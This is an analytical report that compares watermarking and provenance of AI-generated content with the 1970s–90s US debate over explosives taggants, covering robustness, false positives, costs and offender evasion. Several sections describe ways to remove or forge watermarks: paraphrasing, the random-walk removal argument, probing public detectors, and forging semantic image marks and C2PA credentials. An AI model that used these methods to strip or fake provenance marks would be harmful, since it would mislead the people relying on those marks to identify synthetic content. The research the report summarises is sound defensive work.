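A watermark that a detector misses may still be in the image. In *PGID* (2026), one attack defeated the standard detectors for nearly all the image watermarks tested, but an improved detector then found almost 100 percent of the marks. Companies can therefore recheck old pictures with improved detectors, although, as Gowal and colleagues note, they cannot improve the watermark in pictures already in circulation.

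### Text watermarks under paraphrase

Paraphrasing is the obvious threat to a text watermark because it replaces the word choices that carry the signal while keeping the meaning. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, had a small language model reword texts with three kinds of watermark and kept only the paraphrases close in meaning to the original. Every paraphrase of a text with a detectable watermark lost it under the green-list scheme and under Unigram, a variant with one fixed list, as did 58 of 59 under an open-source version of SynthID-Text.

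The sample was smaller than those figures suggest. The detectors had recognised only 9, 5 and 6 of the 30 original texts in each group, so all the paraphrases came from those few texts. The detectors also missed most of the watermarks before any attack, which suggests that the configurations were weak. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger benchmark from 2025, in which the detector found 99.8 percent of unedited SynthID texts.

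Still, WaterPark also found that paraphrasing makes watermarks harder to detect. Moderate rewording cut SynthID detection to 49.8 percent, and one pass through ChatGPT brought detection below 30 percent for all ten methods tested. Text watermarks can work well on text that people copy and paste, but they offer little protection against someone willing to run the text through another model.

### The impossibility argument

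Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no cleverer design can fully solve the problem. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly damaging the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
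- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes lead from one good answer to almost any other within a reasonable time. Mathematicians call this rapid mixing.

The proof relies on the fact that a detector with few false positives must leave most good answers unflagged. An attacker repeatedly makes random changes to a watermarked answer and rejects any that lower its quality, thereby moving at random among good answers. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the starting answer or the secret key, so it is very likely to be unflagged. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

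The attacker only needs an equally good answer, even if it says something different. This works for a student who wants an essay that would get the same grade, but it is less useful to someone who needs to keep a particular claim or the details of a particular picture.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove watermarks from 200-token news passages generated by Llama 2, an open-weight model. The average detection z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, far below any sensible threshold. GPT-4 rated the resulting texts only slightly worse than the originals, averaging about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1. That average covers only texts on which the attack succeeded, so it does not show how often an attack removes the watermark and preserves quality.

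In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. They edited watermarked texts up to a thousand times. In all 4,555 tests, AI judges could tell which of two original texts an edited version came from, so the random changes had not mixed rapidly. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77 percent on a standard accuracy measure against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

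This is good evidence that the generic attack is slow and unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues had already conceded that it was inefficient. It is weaker evidence that watermarks are safe, because a text can lose the statistical pattern in its wording and still be traceable to its original by its subject and structure. The WaterPark results also suggest that plain paraphrasing works better than the generic attack. Both studies used models that are now old, and Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help attackers more than defenders.

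The theorem rules out a guarantee against every attacker, but Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can still keep AI text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. The theorem also matters less in practice if the attacker has an unmarked model of similar quality, because its output has no watermark to remove.

### Detectors that anyone can use

A bomber who uses a magnet to remove taggants from a powder has to handle the explosive on every attempt. Someone trying to remove a watermark from a file can alter it repeatedly without that danger, and can use a public detector to check whether the watermark is still detectable.

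*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008) describes a contest to remove watermarks. A European research network posted three watermarked images in the winter of 2005–06 and put the detector online so contestants could test their altered versions. The prize was for removing the marks with the least damage to the images.

Anyone can now check a picture for Google's watermark in the Gemini app, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Young and colleagues warn against opening a detector to the public without further safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys. Limiting the number of checks would also slow an attacker. Anthropic has been more cautious with text. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only approved organisations (such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers) and some business customers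 can use its detector.

A public detector also has to report its findings correctly, because a detection rate of 99.98 percent in the laboratory is of little use to someone who gets the wrong answer from the app. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. The first answer was that the photograph contained signs of Google's AI, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini missed the watermark in a video if the user had first uploaded an unmarked image in the same chat. Lead Stories suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the detector's results.

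### Forged marks and false credentials

A bomber would need chips in the right sequence of colours to forge a taggant, but forging a watermark may take only software. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that most current schemes use the same key to add and detect the mark, so anyone who obtains the detector's key can also add the mark to anything. This is another reason to offer detection as an online service and keep the key private.

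*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) studies watermarks that software builds into a picture while generating it. An outsider with ordinary access to the service can make a different picture that carries its watermark, without needing the key, and an innocent user may then be blamed for harmful content. The paper also finds a limit on how faithful such forgeries can be.

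In the PGID experiments, standard detectors accepted nearly 100 percent of forged images as genuinely marked, although the improved detector rejected many of them. These results do not directly apply to SynthID-Image, because it adds its mark after generation. Its developers also train the mark to depend on the image, which should make it harder to transfer to another image.

Human work can also acquire a valid mark without any forgery. If Claude translates a person's essay, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries the full watermark. The detector correctly identifies text that Claude processed, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote the essay. Anthropic warns that a mark does not establish authorship. Young and colleagues call the deliberate version of this problem a "reversal" attack, which makes genuine material look synthetic or the reverse.

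Signed metadata has had more concrete failures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's validation tools still showed the signature as valid, while another approved validator showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

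The same researchers changed the date shown for one signed image and the location shown for a signed photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the validators detected neither change. The camera had left the location outside the signed part of the file, which C2PA permits so that people can remove private details later. Genuine records can also fail validation. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

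Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosure or legal evidence. The cryptography is sound, and most of the problems they describe come from what the specification leaves optional or unprotected, so later versions could fix them. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions. A repeat of the Nikon case is harder to prevent, because a camera can sign a false record with a valid key. Young and colleagues think offline cameras will need secure hardware before their records deserve high confidence.

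Using a watermark and signed metadata together helps only if the two agree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines files in which they contradict each other. Each can still pass its own check, so validators need a rule for such conflicts.

### False positives at scale

A detector that wrongly flags one in 100,000 unmarked items will produce about 10,000 false positives across a billion of them. The table applies the same calculation to error rates from the tests above.

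| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False positives per billion unmarked items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Illustration | 10,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | Green-list text scheme, z above 4 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Google's image benchmark | 1 million |
| 5.4 in 100 | Open-source SynthID-Text, Tamim and Khan | 54 million |

The last row is based on only 10 errors in 184 paraphrased human texts, and Google may use a different setting in its products than in its benchmark. The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes today's services make.

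A positive result is also less reliable when marked items are rare, even if the detector is just as accurate. Suppose a website checks a million pictures with a detector that finds nearly all marks and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000. If 1 percent of the pictures are marked, the detector flags about 10,000 correctly and 990 wrongly, so 9 percent of its positive results are false. If only one picture in 10,000 is marked, it flags about 100 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so 91 percent are false.

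*From Forensics to Ecosystems* warns that developers who calibrate a watermark on an unrepresentative sample of human work could wrongly flag some groups' work more often than others'. Software that guesses from writing style whether AI wrote a text has already wrongly flagged non-native English writers' work more often. Watermark detectors avoid some of this bias because they look for a keyed pattern, but Delbianco and colleagues note that length, language and topic can still shift the detectors' scores.

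A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more marked text. In the green-list example, raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 would cut the theoretical number of false positives per billion unmarked texts from about 30,000 to about 300. A 200-token text would then need at least 136 green tokens to be flagged, instead of 129, and a lightly edited marked text may no longer have that many.

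## Estimates of what marking costs

When the Senate considered the taggant bill, it had two estimates of the yearly cost. The Aerospace Corporation, ATF's contractor, expected about $48 million, and the explosives manufacturers expected about $700 million. They disagreed about the price of taggants, and they had also costed different programmes. The breakdown in the Office of Technology Assessment's own 1980 estimate explains most of the gap.

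### Three taggant programmes

For this estimate, the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that taggants worked and were safe, and that their reactions with Herco and Composition B could be eliminated at no extra cost. It collected prices from 3M, explosives makers, distributors and mines. It spread one-time spending over five or ten years at 10 percent interest and gave all costs in 1979 dollars. Each programme combined identification taggants with detection markers and the sensors to find those markers at airports and other guarded sites.

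| Programme | New code for | Bulk blasting agents | Sensors | Identification only | Detection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Each product, each year | Untagged | 800 | $15 million | $22 million | $30 million |
| Baseline | Each product, each shift | Untagged | 1,500 | $25 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| High | Each 10,000 lb of explosive or 2,000 lb of gunpowder | Tagged | 5,000 | $215 million | $65 million | $268 million |

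Doing both costs less than the two parts added together, because they share labour and equipment.

In the baseline, marking would add 5.97 cents, or 12 percent, to the price of a pound of dynamite or a similar packaged explosive, which then sold for about 50 cents. Of that, 2.75 cents is for the identification taggant, wax-coated chips that cost $55 a pound and make up 0.05 percent of the explosive. The detection marker adds 1 cent, factory costs add 1.03 cents and distributor costs add 1.19 cents.

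For gunpowder, the taggant and marker would again add 3.75 cents a pound, but distributors and shops would add about 64 cents, nearly all of it for record-keeping. Makers and sellers of high explosives already had to keep records by date and shift of manufacture, but smokeless powder was exempt, so its sellers would have had to start keeping them. The price of a $9 pound of powder would rise by about 8 percent.

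Most of the jump to $268 million comes from ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, a cheap blasting agent that mines use in bulk. American industry used about 3.4 billion pounds of it a year. At about 5.5 cents a pound for taggants, markers, factory work and records, tagging it would cost $187 million a year. Without the blasting agent, the high programme costs $81 million. Extra sensors account for about $16 million of the difference between that and the baseline. The other $20 million or so is added costs for manufacturers and distributors, mainly because the code changes more often.

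Frequent code changes are expensive because the factory loses production time and creates more waste. The Office of Technology Assessment put the manufacturer's own cost at 0.3 cents a pound for one code per plant per year, 0.6 cents for one per shift, 2.3 cents for one per 20,000 pounds, and 4 cents for one per 10,000 to 12,000 pounds. More frequent changes would give investigators a shorter list of buyers. Changing the code every 10,000 pounds instead of every shift would make the manufacturer's cost nearly seven times as high, and would shorten the list only where a shift produces much more than 10,000 pounds.

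The blasting agent was so cheap that tagging it could have roughly doubled its price. A copper mine sells its copper at a world price and cannot pass on such an increase, so it might have had to leave its poorer ore in the ground. The baseline programme would have had almost no effect on the mine the office studied.

### Why the early estimates differed

The manufacturers' $703 million estimate covered only identification taggants, but it included blasting agents because the bill applied to "any explosive material". Aerospace's $48 million estimate left out blasting agents, which ATF never planned to tag, but included detection markers and 5,000 sensors.

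The manufacturers had also used prices from 3M's pilot plant, where workers did much of the job by hand. Taggants cost $200 a pound there, and reserving each code cost another $100 a year. The reservation fees alone came to $291 million. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, 3M would have charged no such fee under a mandate and would have built a plant that could make taggants far more cheaply. But the manufacturers had also left out the costs of factory work, distribution and government. The office added those costs, corrected the prices, and estimated $215 million for the same programme. The manufacturers had good grounds for their reading of the bill, but they overestimated the programme's cost more than threefold.

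The office's own figures are also rough. It often treated one or two companies as typical of a whole industry, and it called the available estimates of record-keeping costs very crude. The low taggant price depended on 3M, which would have become the only supplier of a product that the law forced others to buy. The office considered price regulation and compulsory licensing, but thought a long-term contract would probably work best. It also warned that some powder makers might drop products instead of paying to tag them, which would leave people who load their own ammunition with less choice.

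Explosives users would have paid about 81 percent of the baseline cost, airline passengers 12 percent and taxpayers 7 percent. ATF recorded $17 million in property damage and 23 deaths from bombings in 1978, and the office thought the true damage was probably considerably higher. The office could not weigh the programme's cost against bombings solved or deterred because it had found no data for calculating how many there would be.

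### Prices in 1998

Eighteen years later, the National Research Council based its estimate on Microtrace's price list for the former 3M chip. The finest chips, 0.18 millimetres across, cost $326 a pound. A dose of 0.05 percent is one pound of taggant per 2,000-pound ton of explosive, so each pound of explosive would contain 16.3 cents' worth of taggant. The larger chips that the Swiss used cost $180 a pound, or 9 cents per pound of explosive.

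| Explosive | Price per pound | Increase with 0.18 mm chips | Increase with 1.19 mm chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate and fuel oil | $0.15 | 109% | 60% |
| Mid-priced explosive | $0.50 | 33% | 18% |
| Premium dynamite | $1.50 | 11% | 6% |

These increases cover only the taggant, not factory work or record-keeping. At the 1980 dose and in 1998 prices, the taggant for a pound of explosive cost roughly 6 cents in 1980 and 8 cents in 1998. The unadjusted increase was sixfold, from 2.75 cents in 1980, but half the weight of the 1980 dose was wax coating, so it contained only half as much taggant, and consumer prices had more than doubled by 1998. A mandate would also have lowered the price. Microtrace told the Council that one size of chip would fall from $200 to $133 a pound if the United States tagged all its cap-sensitive explosives (those that an ordinary detonator can set off).

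The cost of tagging depended far more on which explosives were tagged than on the price of the taggants. American industry made about 5 billion pounds of explosives in 1995, and tagging all of it at 16.3 cents per pound of explosives would have cost $815 million a year. Cap-sensitive explosives made up less than 5 percent of the total, so tagging only those would have cost at most about $41 million a year.

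### Contamination and lawsuits

Taggants could also impose costs on people who never buy explosives, because they stay in the blasted rock and some industries need very pure minerals. The National Research Council heard concerns about contamination from companies and industries including Intel, glass-container makers and sand producers. It noted that traces of copper from detonator wires can make talc unfit for porcelain tile, and that plastic tubing from blasting sometimes floats to the surface of wet concrete. Washing, melting or other processing might remove the taggants, but nobody had tested this. The 1970s pilot had not used tagged explosives in any one place for long enough to show the effects, and Switzerland could not provide evidence because it has no mining industry. The Council considered the problem plausible but had no estimate of its cost.

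The National Research Council also could not estimate the cost of liability. A taggant that leads police to a manufacturer can also lead a victim's lawyer there, so explosives companies might face more lawsuits. Plaintiffs would have trouble winning, because the bomber's crime comes between the sale and the injury, and a taggant that fails to identify the bomber has not caused the explosion. Companies would still have to pay to defend these cases. A taggant that made an explosive less stable would be more serious, since an injured worker could then blame the taggant directly.

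### The Council's verdict

The National Research Council concluded, "Identification tagging of explosives should not be required at the present time." It considered tagging technically feasible but thought the likely benefits too small to justify the cost. Commercial high explosives were the main charge in only a small percentage of American bombings from 1991 to 1995.

The Council also recommended immediate research, so that a tested taggant would be ready if bombings became a greater threat. It said that if bombers began to use packaged, cap-sensitive explosives more often in attacks that caused deaths, injuries or major damage, the government should require manufacturers to tag those explosives with the best technology that had passed the tests.

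This plan avoids most of the expense of tagging blasting agents, and it may lose little forensic value. A blasting agent will not detonate without a cap-sensitive booster, so a taggant in the booster might identify part of a very large bomb. Nobody knew whether enough chips from a booster would survive the explosion of a bomb of 1,000 pounds or more, and the Council wanted tests at that scale.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment had also found the costs reasonable only if the rules weighed them against the benefit to police, and both studies found the case for tagging bulk blasting agents weak. They disagreed mainly about whether the cheaper programme was worthwhile, and neither could measure its benefits.

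### Printers

A printer code needs no new ingredient, because the machine prints the dots with the yellow toner it already contains and uses its existing serial number. Once the manufacturer has designed the feature, the extra cost per page is therefore probably tiny. The manufacturer has to spend time matching a serial number to a sale only when investigators ask it to trace a page.

### Adding a mark to AI output

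A text watermark likewise adds no material, but it takes computing time. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measured that time in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*. They ran a small open-weight model on a single graphics card, in batches of 16 to 256 requests, with 128 tokens per answer. SynthID-Text added 80 to 148 milliseconds to runs that took 3 to 15 seconds. The paper reports this as 0.6 percent of the running time for the largest batches and 4 to 6 percent for the smallest.

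The time a watermark adds depends heavily on how it is programmed. One version of the original green-list scheme reshuffles the vocabulary for each candidate token, which added 27.7 seconds to a batch of 16 and made the run almost ten times as long. Ceppi and Sanchez replaced the shuffle with a quick, separate calculation for each token, which cut the delay to less than 1 percent and detected the watermark about as accurately. They tested their own method, but they have published the software. The percentages should be smaller with a larger model, because the model's computation grows while the watermark's stays about the same.

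Anthropic says that its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and does not change the cost of serving or using Claude. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe. Users elsewhere therefore get a watermark that their governments may not require, though the extra computing hardly matters if the effect is this small.

The larger worry is that marking might lower the quality of answers. In a 2024 trial of SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference in users' ratings, according to Delbianco and colleagues. But a thumbs-up is a rough measure of quality, and Google ran the trial itself and published only totals. Equal ratings were also to be expected, because Google used a setting that leaves the probabilities of any single answer unchanged.

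Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran a closer comparison on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and another without it from a different starting point. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ by chance. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising another model finds the text, by 0.3 percent. On Llama, changing the starting point changed it by 1.5 percent. An AI judge that was not told which answer was watermarked preferred the watermarked one 50 to 52 percent of the time.

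The results for computer code were less reassuring. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests about equally often with and without the watermark, at 61.8 and 61.4 percent. Llama's success rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent, more than chance would readily explain. That drop could matter more to a programmer than a slightly slower answer. The watermark was also of little use for code because the detector could barely tell marked code from unmarked code, scoring 0.55 to 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

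A company can avoid this loss by leaving the watermark off where the wording has to be exact, as Anthropic says it does. That protects the program but leaves some AI output practically unmarked. Nemecek and colleagues point out that companies do not disclose how they decide when to leave the watermark off, so outsiders cannot tell how much output is unmarked.

Strengthening a mark can also make the text worse with little gain in detection. In Ceppi and Sanchez's tests of the original green-list scheme, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, a moderate bonus raised perplexity from about 5.4 to 6.7 and already gave nearly perfect detection of unedited text. A much larger bonus raised perplexity above 12, although detection had almost no room to improve. A provider might still want the stronger signal for text that people are likely to edit, but the prose would be worse.

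Customers may object even if they cannot notice a difference. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling Claude subscriptions over the watermark, but give no number. They blame the cancellations on a lack of evidence that outsiders can check, and argue that companies could cheaply provide some by, for example, releasing matched answers generated with and without the watermark.

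### Reading the marks and handling mistakes

Running detectors also costs money. The EU's code of practice generally requires its signatories to offer a detector for free. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version makes an exception for providers with fewer than a million monthly users whose detectors are expensive to run. Slaughter and May, another law firm, reports that these providers can charge a fee. The exception suggests that the drafters expected detection to be a real burden for small firms. Recognising AI content after someone has stripped its marks is also expensive, but the code makes this optional for all signatories because the drafters considered it too immature to require.

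Free software reduces the cost of adding a mark, since a small developer can use SynthID-Text or the Joint Research Centre's method instead of inventing its own. But the developer still has to protect the key, run the detector, test it regularly and answer people who dispute its results. Delbianco and colleagues propose separate limits for two kinds of error: wrongly attributing a text to a model and wrongly clearing it. To set those limits, a provider needs examples of marked and unmarked text for each kind of editing it claims the watermark can survive.

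Incompatible marks make checking harder. Nemecek and colleagues note that each provider uses its own scheme and keys, with no shared way to check a text. Someone who does not know which model to suspect has to try every detector, and each one adds a chance of error. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. According to Freshfields, the code calls for signatories to provide an interoperable solution so that nobody has to run every detector in turn. A shared service would save users that effort, but it would still need to correct for the added chances of error.

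In its baseline estimate for airport sensors, the Office of Technology Assessment assumed so few false alarms that they would cost nothing. If the rate rose above about 1 in 2,000, airports would have to hire more people to search bags, which would cost about 2.8 cents per checked bag according to a study of two airlines in Boston. With 300 million checked bags a year, that comes to $8.4 million, more than the $6.8 million a year for the sensors themselves, though the office thought the Boston figure was too high for the country as a whole.

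The same goes for the website in the earlier example, which checks a million pictures and wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. If it does this every day and a moderator spends five minutes on each mistake, it needs about 83 hours of work a day, or ten full-time moderators. It could avoid paying them by acting on the flags without checking them, but then the people it wrongly accuses would suffer the consequences.

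Official figures for the EU's digital rules are too broad to show how much marking costs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of changes to digital law. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), a full evaluation of the AI Act is due in 2029.

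Most of the cost of tagging explosives would have come from adding the mark and keeping records. In the 1980 baseline for identification taggants alone, taggants accounted for 45 percent of the cost, factories for 24 percent, distributors for 27 percent, and government administration and tracing for 2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment left out $5.4 million that Aerospace had allowed for extra investigative work. Even with that included, reading and tracing would have made up only about a fifth of the total.

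For AI text, by contrast, reading the mark probably costs more than adding it. Adding it takes a few percent of computing time at most, while the cost of reading it grows with every check and every disputed result. The evidence is weaker for images and video, where a separate neural network may have to process every picture or frame. The comparison also depends on how many people use the detectors. If hardly anyone does, reading the marks will cost little, but a label meant to inform the public will inform very few people.

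## Offenders who use unmarked materials or tools

However well a taggant survives an explosion, it can help only if the bomber used a tagged material. Bombing statistics give a rough upper limit on how often that would happen. In the United States, the limit depended on whether the law covered gunpowder and on how many bombers would switch materials to avoid being traced. The reach of an AI watermark likewise depends on how much harmful content comes from tools that add one and on how many offenders would switch to tools that don't.

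### What American bombs contained

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's study, ATF recorded the explosive filler for 824 devices in 1978, counting exploded bombs, bombs found intact and criminals' accidents.

| Filler, 1978 | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamite and similar commercial high explosives | 251 | 30% |
| Black powder | 171 | 21% |
| Smokeless powder | 157 | 19% |
| Military explosives | 54 | 7% |
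| Blasting agents | 8 | 1% |
| Chemicals | 7 | 1% |
| Other | 176 | 21% |

The office used these figures and a set of laboratory results to estimate which materials were used in the roughly 870 explosive bombings that year against substantial targets, which excluded mailboxes and open land. Commercial high explosives accounted for about 270 and gunpowder for about 300. Tagging both would have covered 66 percent of the bombings, and tagging high explosives alone 31 percent. Another 428 attacks used incendiary devices, which no taggant programme could have covered.

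The estimate is sensitive to how ATF counted dynamite. The agency recorded dynamite in only 30 devices in 1977 but in 251 in 1978, after it changed its method and began to count dynamite still in its sticks as a filler.

By the 1990s commercial high explosives had become rare in American bombs. The National Research Council compiled yearly figures on reported bombings and attempts from 1992 to 1996 that used gunpowder, pyrotechnics (mostly fireworks) or high explosives. The table shows the totals of those figures.

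| Explosive, 1992–96 | Bombings and attempts | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder and substitutes | 3,267 | 48 | 414 |
| Pyrotechnics | 1,754 | 14 | 336 |
| High explosives | 213 | 203 | 1,609 |

High explosives appeared in 4 percent of these incidents but caused 77 percent of the deaths. Two truck bombs, at the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995, accounted for 174 of those deaths. The bombers mixed the main charges themselves, so a rule for packaged explosives would not have applied. Excluding those two attacks, high explosives killed 29 people in five years and gunpowder killed 48.

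The figures for the two decades are not strictly comparable, because the later ones cover only three kinds of filler and combine ATF and FBI data. The two agencies' counts often differed. For 1995, ATF counted 286 gunpowder bombings and attempts and the FBI counted 624, apparently because a new FBI form combined black and smokeless powder, so ATF could not assign those cases to either category. Still, even if the number of high-explosive incidents doubled, their share would remain below 8 percent.

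The Council set aside 59 percent of gunpowder bombings from 1992 to 1994 as minor because they had caused no casualties and less than $1,000 in damage, or were attempts against trivial targets. Roughly six in ten of the people killed by gunpowder bombs each year were apparently making or delivering the bomb, so police would seldom need a taggant to identify them.

### Four groups of bombers

A bomber's response to taggants would depend on his skill and motive. The Office of Technology Assessment divided bombers into four groups and estimated each group's share from FBI records for 1974 to 1978.

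| Group | Share | Bombings a year | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 12% | 107 | Highly motivated, work in groups, strike repeatedly |
| Criminals | 11% | 98 | From petty extortionists to professional killers |
| Mentally disturbed | 38% | 340 | Highly motivated but poorly trained, act alone, seldom repeat |
| Vandals and experimenters | 39% | 348 | Weakly motivated, few resources, do little damage |

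The shares are based on the minority of recent cases in which police had established a motive. The FBI assigned a motive to 96 percent of bombings in 1974 but to only 33 percent in 1978, and it revised its categories during that period. The office assumed that the unexplained bombings had the same mix of motives as the explained ones. That is doubtful, because the motive of a professional who leaves no trace is harder to establish than that of a man who blows up his former employer's car.

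The third group's name is also misleading. The office formed the group by combining the FBI's categories of animosity, revenge, reprisal and suicide, so many of the people in it may have been angry rather than ill.

The smaller groups, separatist terrorists and the more professional criminals, together accounted for a disproportionate share of the bombings that caused casualties or serious damage, almost 40 percent. They were also the best able to obtain or make untagged explosives.

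### Whether bombers would bother

The Office of Technology Assessment consulted explosives experts in industry and government, and almost all of them said that bombers could evade a taggant programme. Almost all the police and terrorism specialists it consulted said that most bombers, including terrorists, would not take the trouble. Both answers can be true, since bombers who are able to evade the programme may not bother to.

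The manufacturers argued that a government should assume bombers will use any available countermeasure. They said the most dangerous bombers were also the most willing and able to do so. They also feared that widespread evasion would lead police to demand taggants in more products, at a growing cost to industry.

Police officers argued that the ways around taggants are risky for bombers. Stealing explosives means committing a second crime, and buying them on the black market means trusting a seller who may be an informer. Homemade explosives can go off early or fail. In the mid-1970s, premature explosions already accounted for about 23 percent of all bombing deaths, and most of those explosions involved commercial materials. The officers also said that bombers generally use whatever is easiest to get. The Weather Underground, a radical left-wing group, apparently bought much of its explosive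 legally in New Hampshire.

Theft records give this view some support. Thieves took about 42,000 pounds of blasting agents in 1978, yet these turned up in only eight bombs. Bombers were evidently not searching hard for alternatives to dynamite and gunpowder. But explosives could rarely be traced after a bomb went off, so bombers had little reason to search, and their behavior then is weak evidence of how they would respond to a mandate.

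The office also drew an analogy with hijacking. From 1969 to 1972, hijackers seized 20 to 30 airliners a year on flights from US airports. After the government required passenger screening in 1973, the number fell to one that year and averaged 4.5 a year after that, even though people could think of ways to get a weapon through. The office acknowledged that armed marshals and other countries becoming less welcoming to hijackers may have contributed. The analogy suits detection markers much better than identification taggants. A hijacker at a checkpoint risks immediate failure, whereas an identification taggant only makes a later arrest more likely, which may not deter a bomber who expects never to become a suspect.

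### What the police chiefs expected

To get a wider range of opinion, the office sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The report's main text gives a response rate of about 15 percent, but its appendix gives 114 replies to 980 questionnaires, which is under 12 percent. The people who replied were probably those most interested in bombings, and 41 percent of them worked in places with 25,000 inhabitants or fewer. The mistake about a single last legal purchaser in the material sent with the questionnaire may also have made them too optimistic.

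The table shows the percentage of respondents who expected taggants to raise arrests by more than a quarter and, for each way a bomber might respond, the percentage who thought it more than 25 percent likely.

| Type of bomber | Large rise in arrests | Switch to another explosive | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 21% | 59% | 36% |
| Organised crime | 26% | 62% | 37% |
| Psychopaths | 40% | 39% | 49% |
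| Crimes of passion | 47% | 32% | 52% |
| Revenge | 56% | 40% | 47% |

The chiefs were less confident than the police experts whom the office had interviewed. Around six in ten thought that terrorists and organised criminals would often switch to foreign, stolen or homemade explosives. The question didn't separate the three, however, and stolen explosives could still contain taggants. The chiefs were more hopeful about catching people who bombed out of anger. These bombers plan less and usually have an obvious connection to the victim, which may already lead police to them, so a taggant might help more in prosecuting them than in finding them.

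The office mostly sided with the police. It concluded that countermeasures would work if bombers carried them out correctly, but that most bombers would fail to do so. Taggants could therefore have significant value even if some people evaded them, but their value against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals was "open to question". This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but it is still a forecast, because American bombers had not yet faced a market in which most explosives were tagged.

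### How gunpowder dropped out

Gunpowder was the easiest substitute because it was already the most common filler for bombs and almost anyone could buy it. Federal law did not regulate retail sales of smokeless powder in any amount, or of black powder in amounts under 50 pounds, according to the National Research Council's 1998 report on powders. Very little gunpowder was stolen in the 1970s, evidently because bombers found it simpler to buy.

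The Office of Technology Assessment included gunpowder in its baseline programme and warned that a programme without it would be of "relatively limited utility". The police chiefs estimated that if only packaged explosives contained taggants, an average of 55 percent of the bombers who used them would switch to powder. Applied to the 1978 figures, this would cut the number of bombings with a tagged explosive from 270 (31 percent of explosive bombings) to about 120 (14 percent). The 55 percent is a guess by a small and unrepresentative group, but even a much smaller shift would matter because less than a third of explosive bombings would involve a tagged explosive to begin with.

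Like the explosives makers, the powder makers opposed the bill on grounds of safety, cost and doubtful value to police. They had good evidence on safety. After its Herco powder reacted with the taggant, Hercules said it did not consider the mixture safe and stopped all work on it.

Powder manufacturers also had a problem that dynamite makers did not share. People who load their own ammunition can adjust the amount of powder in a cartridge but not how it burns, so each brand has to behave the same from one can to the next. Manufacturers keep it consistent by blending several batches. They also return substandard powder to the production line and recycle old military stock. If each batch had its own taggant, a single can might contain several codes.

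The National Rifle Association fought the proposal on behalf of the people who bought the powder, some of whom feared that sales records would be used to register gun owners. The association and the powder industry each had a seat on the office's advisory panel. By the 1990s, about 3.5 million Americans bought these powders for sport each year, according to an industry estimate cited by the National Research Council. Loading their own ammunition could save these buyers up to half the shop price and gave them more control over how it performed.

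In 1981 a House committee cited the Office of Technology Assessment's findings and concluded that taggant technology was not advanced enough to justify either a mandate or more research, so the testing that might have resolved the Herco problem stopped. When the National Research Council studied the question in the late 1990s, it knew of no federally funded work on taggants in explosives since that testing stopped. It still could not say whether any taggant was compatible with all powders.

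The Antiterrorism Act of 1996 kept gunpowder out of the main study of explosives and ordered a separate study of it. This split made it harder to assess substitution, because bombers can choose among all these materials but each committee could study only some. The powder committee also left out pyrotechnics, which were used in a third of the incidents in the 1992–96 table. But it warned that bombers might turn to pyrotechnics and homemade mixtures if manufacturers tagged powder sold for reloading.

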